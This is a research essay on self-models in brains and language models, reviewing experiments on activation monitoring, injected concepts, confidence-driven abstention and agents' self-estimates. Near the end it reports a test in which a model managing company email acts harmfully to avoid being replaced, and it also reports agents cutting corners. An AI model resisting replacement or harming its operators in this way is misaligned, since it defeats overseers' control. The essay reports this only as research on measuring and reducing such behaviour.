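Showing that one self-model has causal power doesn't show that the self-model people report has any. People's claims about awareness could come from the attention schema, as Wilterson and Graziano propose, and still have no effect on attention. In several rubber hand experiments, people misjudged where their hand was but reached accurately with it. Rosenthal cites evidence that people sometimes invent explanations for their choices and are wrong about which mental states they are in. To find out whether a self-report affects behaviour, researchers have to change the report without changing the model that controls the behaviour.

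An inaccurate self-description may still be useful. Graziano and colleagues compare people's idea of their own consciousness to a city map, which helps people find their way even though the city isn't flat or made of coloured lines. Showing that people use their self-description for control requires separate evidence.

In *Why should any body have a self?*, Hohwy and Michael explain how a self-model can influence what it describes. In their theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. To do this, it must model the causes of that input, some of which lie within the person. Someone who keeps leaving parties early might infer that they are becoming introverted, or that the parties have got worse. Hohwy and Michael identify the self with these hidden inner causes, including traits, desires and habits. The person's model of these causes influences what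 they do next, and so becomes one of the causes. Someone who learns from their own behaviour that they love classical music may move to Vienna, where they will hear more of it.

*Symposium on Letheby and Gerrans, “Self unbound”* recounts that Letheby and Gerrans agree that the self-model does many of the jobs people attribute to a self. They disagree with Hohwy and Michael about whether this makes it a self, but whether it counts as one doesn't affect what the model causes.

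An inner cause and the model of it can have separate effects. A love of classical music may lead someone to go to concerts before they notice that they love it. To measure the added effect of noticing, an experimenter would have to change the person's self-model without changing their taste in music.

Hohwy and Michael describe a woman whose two brain hemispheres could no longer communicate normally. Researchers instructed her right hemisphere to leave the room. When they asked her left hemisphere what she was doing, she said she was going to get a soda, and then she got one. Her explanation was wrong about why she had stood up, but it seems to have guided what she did next. A single case can't rule out that she wanted a soda anyway.

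If the explanation did guide her, it worked as a target rather than an estimate. When an attention model wrongly places attention too far to the left, the controller compensates by sending it too far to the right. A false self-description can instead make behaviour more like the description. Hohwy and Michael cite the philosopher Mark Alfano's argument that calling people generous can lead them to act generously. Researchers testing a false self-description may therefore see behaviour that makes it true instead of an overcorrection, so they need to decide before the test which they expect.

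## Whether language models can monitor and adjust their internal states on request

A language model has internal quantities that could be regulated. One is how strongly the network represents a concept, such as aquariums, while it writes about something else. Another is how much weight its attention gives to each earlier word. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe metacognition as a loop in which a system monitors its own processing and uses the result to control it. They also found no agreed definition of the term for language models, and many researchers use it for any model that checks and revises its answers. Most experiments on activations test either whether a model can report an internal state or whether it can change one, but not both.

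### Where a loop can exist in a transformer

A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token and updates the list layer by layer. Leaving out some details, layer l updates token t like this:

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention[h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1)] + further processing

Here h(t, l) is the list for token t after layer l. Attention reads the lists that the previous layer produced for token t and all earlier tokens. The processing that follows uses only token t's list.

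Later layers can therefore respond to what earlier layers did, and later tokens can respond to stored results from earlier tokens. In both cases, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 20 represents aquariums too strongly on the fifth token, layer 21 can use that result to compensate on the sixth. Layer 20 can't, because its input comes only from layer 19. In a network with 62 layers, a signal can take at most 62 such steps before it reaches the top. It can return to the first layer only when the model writes a token, which then becomes input. A standard transformer therefore has to write text to keep a feedback loop going, unlike a thermostat, which can repeat its loop for years.

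The attention mechanism isn't a model of attention, just as an arm isn't a body schema. It passes on only a weighted average of values. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the values 10 and 0 give 9, but so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on the values 12 and 6. The next layer therefore can't recover the weights from the result alone. To have an attention schema, the network would need another state that tracked the weights and helped set them. Training might produce one without anyone designing it, or engineers might add one, as Saxena and colleagues tried to do with their ASAC module.

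In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators for assessing AI consciousness, based on scientific theories of consciousness. The indicator from attention schema theory is a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and enables control over it. A system that has attention but no such model does not qualify. The ASAC module would meet this indicator only in part, because it makes no predictions. To show that an ordinary language model meets it, researchers would have to find activations that track and predict the attention weights, then show that changing those activations redirects attention. Even then, the finding would count as evidence of consciousness only to the extent that attention schema theory is right.

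The experiments below test whether a language model can report or change how strongly its activations point in some direction. The system being controlled is the activations rather than attention, and the task doesn't require a model of attention.

### Giving a model feedback on its own activations

People can learn to alter their own brain activity by watching a measure of it, a method called neurofeedback. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a computer turns recorded brain activity into a score that sets the size of a circle on a screen. People try to make the circle larger, although nobody tells them what the score measures.

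Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this for Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and for smaller Qwen 2.5 models. They used sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens to get a list h̄, then measured how far h̄ pointed along a chosen direction w:

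label = 1 if w·h̄ > θ, otherwise 0

The threshold θ was the median, so each label applied to half of the sentences. The prompt showed the model up to 256 sentences with their labels. In the reporting task, the model had to give the label of a new sentence. In the control tasks, it had to "imitate" label 0 or label 1. In one version it wrote its own sentence, and in the other the researchers forced it to output a randomly chosen one.

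Models could report and shift some directions much more easily than others. The easiest was the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The rest were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and models did better with the high-ranking ones. But models reported labels far less accurately than a simple classifier with full access to the activations.

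Ji-An and colleagues measured control with Cohen's d, the gap between the average activations under the two instructions divided by their typical spread. The effect was much smaller when the researchers chose the sentence, and close to zero in early layers. It was generally larger in deeper layers and in bigger models. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their usual range.

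To estimate how much of the activation space a model can control, they compared the effect on the intended direction with the average effect on all the components they measured:

precision = |d on the target| / average |d|

Precision was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 from the 128th onwards. They conclude that the controllable space has between 32 and 128 dimensions, which is at most about 3 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The estimate is rough, because they tested no components between the 32nd and the 128th, and a precision of 1 is an arbitrary cutoff. Control was also poorly targeted, since a prompt about one of the high-ranking components was usually less effective at shifting that component than prompts about other directions.

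### Did the models need access to their activations?

A model could succeed at these tasks just by reading the examples. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people and those labelled 0 are about cheating, the model can work out the rule and write another sentence about helping people. Its activations will then shift because of what it wrote.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this explanation for the reporting task. They trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before any layer had processed them. These classifiers predicted the principal-component labels at least as well as the language model did. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, which gave a direction unrelated to morality. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would have reached by always giving the more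 common label. This test may be slightly harsh, since a direction fitted to random labels probably captures little of the variation in the activations, and Ji-An and colleagues had already found such directions hard to report. The first test clearly shows that a model could do the original task without monitoring its activations, though it doesn't rule out that the models sometimes monitored them.

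Forcing the model to output a particular sentence doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Aoki and colleagues point out, a model told to imitate label 1 may plan a kind sentence, and that plan may remain in its activations when the researchers substitute their own sentence. They therefore removed the examples. The model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and received only a score from 0 to 100, which it had to maximise. In one condition, activations typical of, say, positive sentiment raised the score. In another they lowered it, and in a third the score was random.

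The study made 120 comparisons across four Llama and Qwen models, three kinds of content and five depths in the network. Half measured activations, and half measured how the model classified the sentence when asked. The two rewards had significantly different effects in the right direction in 45 comparisons, but every effect was small, with d or its equivalent below 0.5. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45, and true or false statements for only 8.

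Even some of the sentiment results may not reflect control. At the middle layer, positivity rose over the session under all three kinds of score, including the random one. This drift raises the scores when positivity earns points and lowers them when negativity does. Seeing scores rise might also make the activations more positive, simply because it is good news, without any attempt to control them.

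### A comparison with an outside writer

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model has inside knowledge of its own activations. In the test, one model writes sentences that are scored from another model's activations. If a model can consult its own activations, it should raise its own score more than an equally skilled outside model can. The researchers used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. On their scale, 100 points covers the range of nearly all ordinary sentences.

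After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and none of the five models tested had a significant advantage with its own scores. The two successful models were evidently good at learning from the scores which sentences to write.

Baldelli and colleagues then fixed the sentence and tested ten models for 30 turns. Each session had matching control sessions with random scores. They calculated

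effect = (real − random when told to maximise) − (real − random when told to minimise)

This cancels any drift that is the same under both instructions. Only three models showed an effect, of 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven, the effect was at most 0.2 points in either direction. Telling the two Qwen models how the score worked made no difference.

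These three results are the best neurofeedback evidence that a model can change its activations while its text stays the same, though Baldelli and colleagues can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions. The 1.8-point effect is real but tiny, and it provides little evidence about self-models. The researchers measure the activations and put the score in the conversation, so the model doesn't need its own estimate of the state it is trying to change. It does need a way to find out which internal changes raise the score, and nobody has yet traced how the three models do this.

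### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

In a simpler test of control, researchers name the concept. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked nine Claude models, made by the AI company Anthropic, to write out a given sentence and to "think about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums, as they did so. In the comparison condition, the prompt told the model not to think about the word. Lindsey measured how closely the activations h on each token of the sentence matched a vector v for the concept:

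similarity = h·v / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

A similarity of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most represented it more strongly than unrelated words. The gap between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the network and was typically larger in the older, less capable models. In those models, the word was still represented in the last layer, close to where the network chooses its next word. In Claude Opus 4.1, its representation had faded to the level of unrelated words by that layer, so the word could be active earlier in the network without influencing the text.

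*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Gemma-3-27B, which takes images as well as text. The prompt named a concept that wasn't in the picture and told the model either to imagine it or not to think about it while writing "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the pictured object. At each layer measured between the 37th and the last, the named concept was stronger under the "imagine" instruction for 95 to 99 per cent of 150 concepts. For concepts that the prompt didn't mention, the figure was between 35 and 59 per cent, with no consistent advantage for either instruction. The effect is therefore reliable, but these percentages don't measure its size.

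The instruction "don't think about aquariums" probably leaves a trace in a model's activations because it names the concept. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept is easiest to detect in the activations when the prompt simply mentions it, somewhat harder when the prompt tells the model to suppress it, and far harder when it is absent. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more accessible, especially after a long distracting passage, and that some attention heads in the middle layers amplify the forbidden word. However, according to Baldelli and colleagues, a broad 2026 study by Kowalski and colleagues found that "don't think" could make a concept no easier to detect than if the prompt had never mentioned it. The size of the trace may depend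 on the model and the detection method.

Mentioning the word can't explain the gap between the two instructions, because both contain it. Whether the sentence is positive or negative isn't enough to explain it either, because the gap shrank or vanished when Lindsey tried pairs such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". Promising the model a reward if it thought about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction, but promising it a reward if the person writing the prompt thought about aquariums had little or no effect. The model's response therefore depends on who is supposed to do the thinking.

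Adjusting an internal state on request still doesn't require a self-model. Instructions to talk about a topic are also addressed to the model, and models get plenty of practice following them. Lindsey suggests that such an instruction marks the topic as worth attending to, so that attention heads carry more of it forward to later tokens. An instruction to think about a topic may use the same mechanism without the final step of saying the word. In this account, nothing needs to measure how strongly the concept is already represented, so the control is feedforward, like turning up the heating because of the weather outside. Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not need introspection, and cautions that the study used few prompts and that a concept vector may carry meanings besides the intended one.

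### Noticing a concept that researchers have added

There is better evidence for monitoring on request, though it is still patchy. Lindsey told models that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations, then on some trials added the vector for a concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. They reported the injection before writing anything about the concept, so they couldn't have inferred it from their own text.

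Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had seemed to detect injections in the usual test, but they often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. These models may have been reacting to anything unusual. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

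In at least one model, Gemma-3-27B, the reports depend on the content of the injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed the model a blank grey image and injected a concept while it answered. It reported an injection and gave the exact word on 31 per cent of trials, compared with 3 per cent when they only asked for the first word that came to mind. In 972 trials without an injection, it reported an injection three times. None of the other five models they tested showed a clear advantage of this kind.

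But small changes to the set-up made Gemma's correct reports much rarer. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate of correct reports, counting close matches, fell from 35 to 3 per cent. Asking about the injection before asking about the image reduced it to zero. The information was still present in the second case, because adding a vector at a later layer that favoured "yes" raised the rate to 39 per cent. The network had apparently registered the concept without reporting it, much as some patients can point to a touch they can't consciously feel.

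### Connecting the monitoring to the control

In Lindsey's results, the most capable Claude models were best at noticing injected concepts, but older ones typically showed a larger gap between "think" and "don't think". This counts against the same self-model supporting both monitoring and control, because models that were better at one should then probably be better at the other. The evidence is only suggestive, since the models differ in many ways and a large gap isn't necessarily a sign of good control. Lindsey also expects the two abilities to rely on very different mechanisms.

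Singh and colleagues set a high standard for saying that a state represents the model's own processing. They imagine a network that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever its activations become unusually large. The report would often be right, but a simple alarm triggered by large activations could produce it. A better case would need evidence that the state tracks the alteration rather than just the size of the activations, and that other parts of the network use the state, for example to express doubt or make a correction.

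Researchers could look for such a correction by disturbing a concept while the model is supposed to be thinking about it. Suppose the instruction normally produces a similarity of u, and the researchers add a vector that would change it by d. If the network corrects a fraction k of the disturbance on later tokens, the similarity there should be

u + (1 − k)·d

If u is 0.10 and d is 0.04, a network that only follows the instruction should reach 0.14, and one that also corrects half of the disturbance should reach 0.12. A downward disturbance should produce an upward correction. The researchers would have to measure this in layers after the one where they added the vector, because the correction can't affect earlier layers. They would also need to add the same vector without the instruction, since networks may dampen any unusual activation. None of the neurofeedback or "think about" experiments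 described here included such a disturbance. A correction that depended on the instruction would be good evidence that the network was estimating the concept's strength and using the estimate to control it.

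## Self-monitoring that language models use without being asked

A language model that answers some questions and declines others may be using an estimate of its own knowledge, even if nobody has told it to examine its activations. This unprompted use would be more like the body schema than instructed control is, because the body schema guides a reach whether or not the person thinks about it. As with other self-models, the best evidence comes from altering the internal signal and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

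### Recognising a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an early example in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the models' activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits them into a few directions, called latents, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. One latent responded almost exclusively to known names and another to unknown ones, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown or the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

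The unknown-name latent affects whether the chat model declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues added it to the activations, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and they could also make it claim ignorance about a famous player. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write to the latent's direction, the model declined far less often. The latent also weakens the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name. It helps to control attention, but it isn't an attention schema because it represents information about the name, not where attention is.

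The added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, so they might have disturbed the network in other ways. The weight edit is better evidence because it removes only one direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no way to decline. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. In the prompt, they recommended caution and warned that some questions might have no right answer, but they didn't tell the model to consult its confidence.

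GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 per cent of the questions. It got 69.1 per cent of the others right, compared with 63.7 per cent of all the questions in the first round. Kumaran and colleagues modelled its choices as

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and the β's are weights fitted to the data. The difficulty score was the share of correct answers GPT-4o gave over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In a fuller model that also included the question's wording and subject matter, confidence had about ten times the effect of any other predictor. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its first-round confidence was about 77 per cent.

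The researchers then altered the signal in Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activations on two sets of 25 questions, all of which it had answered correctly. It strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining in one set, and only weakly in the other. Adding the difference (strong minus weak) to the activations reduced abstention from 28.2 to 7.0 per cent, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5 per cent. The largest change to the activations was only about 6 per cent of their usual size, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

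It is less certain that this direction represents confidence. The researchers selected the questions partly by how likely the model was to abstain, so it may partly represent "choose the abstain option". Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when that option is "abstain", so the shift is nearly the same as the choice it is meant to explain. A direction taken from the first round, when the model couldn't abstain, would provide a cleaner test.

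The signal is also a fairly weak indicator of whether an answer is right. Activations taken from Gemma just before it answered ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 59 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.59), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found something similar in Gemma 3's stated confidence. Whether the model committed to an answer or abstained accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in stated confidence after controlling for correctness, while correctness accounted for 0.2 per cent. A self-estimate can therefore strongly influence behaviour without being accurate.

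Language models seem to form some estimates of their confidence before anyone asks for them. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied models that state their confidence after answering. By blocking attention between particular tokens and swapping activations, they found that the network gathers information about confidence from the answer, stores it at the first token after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a rating.

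In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models without asking how confident they were. Models could answer a question or pass it to a teammate to maximise the team's score. Ackerman compared these choices with whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test, controlling for cues such as the question's topic and length. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation never exceeded 0.3. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the uncertainty in the model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Some models rarely passed questions even to a teammate who had always been right. Ackerman didn't alter the uncertainty, so these results show only that it predicts the choice.

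A model may also use its confidence without adjusting to the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing and a mistake loses nine. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 per cent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for mistakes from 0 to 100 and found that models hardly changed how often they abstained, even though their stated confidence was informative enough to support a better policy. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models abstained more when the prompt gave them a higher confidence threshold. Models may be able to apply a threshold they are given but fail to work out a suitable one from the penalties.

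### The model's ability or the question's difficulty

All these signals might describe the question instead of the model. Almost every model has little information about obscure names, and most models fail on the same hard questions. A signal that meant "few people know this" would make a model decline many questions it would get wrong, without representing anything about the model itself.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports this simpler reading. After training on both models' records, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B had answered correctly better than Llama3-70B did. Part of its advantage could come from knowing more of the answers, but neither model showed much sign of special knowledge of itself even when the answers were hidden.

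Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can miss self-knowledge because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. Over all the questions, the other model's activations usually worked about as well. When they looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, in all three models tested, but none on mathematical ones.

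The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if the signal partly reflected whether the network had retrieved a fact from memory. So some of the signal seems to be about the particular model. But Ashuach and colleagues didn't test whether the models use that part when they decide to answer.

Researchers could test whether a model's abstention follows its own ability by training two copies of the model on different facts. They could invent 200 people, train copy A on facts about the first hundred and copy B on facts about the rest, and mention all 200 names equally often in both copies' training. If abstention follows ability, each copy should decline questions about the other's people, and the internal signal should differ in the same way. A signal that only tracked familiar names or hard questions would be the same for both groups.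 If the researchers then added A's "unknown" signal while it answered questions about its own hundred people, it should start to decline them.

### Returning to the topic under steering

Some models also correct themselves partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), including Graziano, asked five models to explain things while activation steering pushed them towards an unrelated topic at every token. In one response, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began again. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the steering was still on.

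Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 responses, and the restart improved the answer in 3.8 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models restarted successfully in less than 1 per cent of responses. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses. The judge counted only restarts that a model announced, so smaller models may have recovered more often than these figures suggest.

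McKenzie and colleagues paired Llama-3.3-70B's normal responses with either the right question or the wrong one, and found 26 latents whose activity differed between the two cases. Zeroing these latents reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing similarly active random latents caused no reduction. The 26 latents therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happen without them. About half were more active when the response didn't match the question and the rest when it did, so they probably don't form a single off-topic detector.

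The model can restart without monitoring its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the off-topic openings as the start of its own response, without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, against 2 to 3 per cent of comparable cases with steering. About 95 per cent of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. The off-topic text is evidently enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes correction harder. This is still a feedback loop, but it runs through the text. The model may only be detecting that the text doesn't fit the question, which would be just as true if somebody else had written it.

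The model's recovery after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues to push it off topic. McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of steered text in three conditions. It scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before it, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered response, and 54.5 when Llama-3.3-70B wrote it after its own restarts. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery, and that the rest might come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms. Selection may also explain some of it. They count a restart as resistance only if it improves the answer, so the third condition was selected for success, while the second includes whatever the model wrote.

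Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often under steering, but didn't change the share of restarts that improved the answer.

### An error signal that doesn't correct errors

A network can also contain information about its mistakes without using that information to correct them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations whether its written solution to a maths problem was wrong. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, yet the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

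Difficulty alone doesn't explain the signal. In four models, wrong solutions had higher error scores on average than right solutions to the same problem, although the gap was tiny in Qwen2.5-14B. After the first step of a solution, the classifier that used activations scored 0.79, whereas one that used only the words scored 0.59. The activations may still reflect an error that a careful reader could find in the text, because the second classifier mostly counted words and couldn't follow the mathematics. Yuan and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the model conceals what it has detected.

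They tried to use the signal in four ways: steering against it, choosing the solution with the lowest error score, asking the model to revise suspect solutions, and copying in activations from correct solutions. None produced more than a small improvement, and the last often wrecked the output. They conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal. But a signal can have effects even if manipulating it doesn't produce right answers, just as moving the needle on a fuel gauge may make the driver stop for petrol but doesn't fill the tank.

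The steering experiment provides better evidence than the other three. Yuan and colleagues changed the activations h to

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is the error direction. With α = 1, this removes the direction completely. If the models had been using it to catch mistakes, their accuracy should have fallen. Instead it went from 53 to 55 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60 to 61 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter one. The models apparently didn't depend on this direction to correct their reasoning, though other directions could carry the same information. The experiment didn't measure whether removing it changed their stated confidence or their willingness to answer.

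### Agents that estimate their own success

Self-estimates matter more for agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or code editor. An agent that could accurately estimate its abilities could decline tasks it would fail.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it earned a dollar for succeeding or lost a dollar for failing. The researchers selected the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that perfectly predicted its success would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

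All the models were overconfident, but their choices were roughly rational given their estimates. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost nothing. Sonnet 3.5's stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. Its decisions might also have drawn on information that the stated estimates left out. Researchers could test whether the stated estimate itself affects the decision by changing "80 per cent" to "30 per cent" in the model's response before it decides.

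Working on a task doesn't reliably improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. When Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for updates during longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work did, although the difference wasn't always significant.

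*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) distinguishes agents that don't know their limits from agents that know them but act wrongly, for example by calling a tool they don't need. The agents' self-awareness correlated with how often they succeeded, but general ability could improve both.

### Budgets and the space an agent has left

Agents also don't always adapt to limits on their resources. According to *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.8 searches when it was allowed 30 and 14.2 when it was allowed 100. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict upper and lower limits on the resources they would still need, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at this (a correlation of about 0.35). Still, stopping early in response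 to the alerts saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed runs. Further training made the agents better at raising alerts and stopping.

An agent's estimate of its resources can change how it works, and the clearest sign of this is a case where the estimate was wrong. In 2025 the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised its work and made quicker decisions as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Fortune (2025) reports that it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of space. Anthropic found the tendency too strong to fix by shortening the conversation, so engineers had to restart the agent with an empty window and a handover note. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour had disappeared in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

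The blogger fischerafael recounts in *The model that learned to worry* that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. When Cognition switched on a million-token window but let the model use only 200,000, the model stopped rushing. The change raised the limit the model appeared to be working to without giving it more usable space. This comes close to the third of the four checks, in which a specific error in a self-model produces the matching error in behaviour, but it is a second-hand account of an engineering fix, not a controlled experiment.

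A controlled version would give the same model the same task and vary only the token limit stated in the prompt. If the model starts to wrap up at 80 per cent of the stated limit, it should do so after 160,000 tokens when that limit is 200,000 and after 240,000 when it is 300,000. If it responds only to the length of the conversation, it should start at the same point in both cases.

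## Whether a language model's description of its own character regulates its behaviour

Suppose a language model working as a coding agent describes itself as a careful assistant, then writes a command that would delete a folder with no backup. What should happen next depends on how the description functions. If it is a state estimate, the command is evidence against it, and the model should describe itself as less careful. If it is a reference signal, the model should keep the description and withdraw the command. If it is only a report, neither the description nor the command has to change.

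A description can also affect behaviour without regulating it. The words "I am a careful assistant" might act as a standing influence that makes careful commands more likely from the start, much as a heater left on low keeps a room warmer. Regulation also requires correcting deviations, as a thermostat does.

### Training on a description

Developers often write a document, called a constitution or model specification, that describes the character they want a model to have, and then train the model on it. For *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous and a sarcastic one. They trained three small models to prefer answers written in character, then trained them further on 12,000 texts in which the models reflected on their own character or talked to themselves.

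Maiya and colleagues measured the effect without asking the models about themselves. They told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and another model judged which trait the reply displayed. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so training had given them much the same character. The new characters also withstood attempts to break them better than those created by a prompt or by activation steering. But the training included examples of the desired behaviour, so the self-descriptions may explain little of the effect.

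In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of describing a model's character from the effect of training it on examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed its taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same taste to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must come from the descriptions.

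Li and colleagues then ran a more serious test in which a model managing a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents about the model's specification, followed by examples of good conduct in simple conversations, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rate nearly as much. The description seems to have changed what the models learned from the examples. Its whole effect could have occurred during training, like that of the self-predictions that simplify a network and then have no further use.

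Descriptions of AI systems in general have a less certain effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent by adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to its early training, and a weaker effect remained after later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. Stories about good and bad AI systems had the expected effects on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the stories. But after the model was trained on reasoning problems, its average score on tests where it acted as an agent was about the same whichever stories had been in its training.

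### A belief about being incapable

A self-description can affect tasks it doesn't mention. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained one version of each model on reactions written as if by someone who believed they were incapable, and another on reactions to the same events written as if by someone who believed they were capable. Hardly any of the reactions stated the belief, and none was about answering factual questions.

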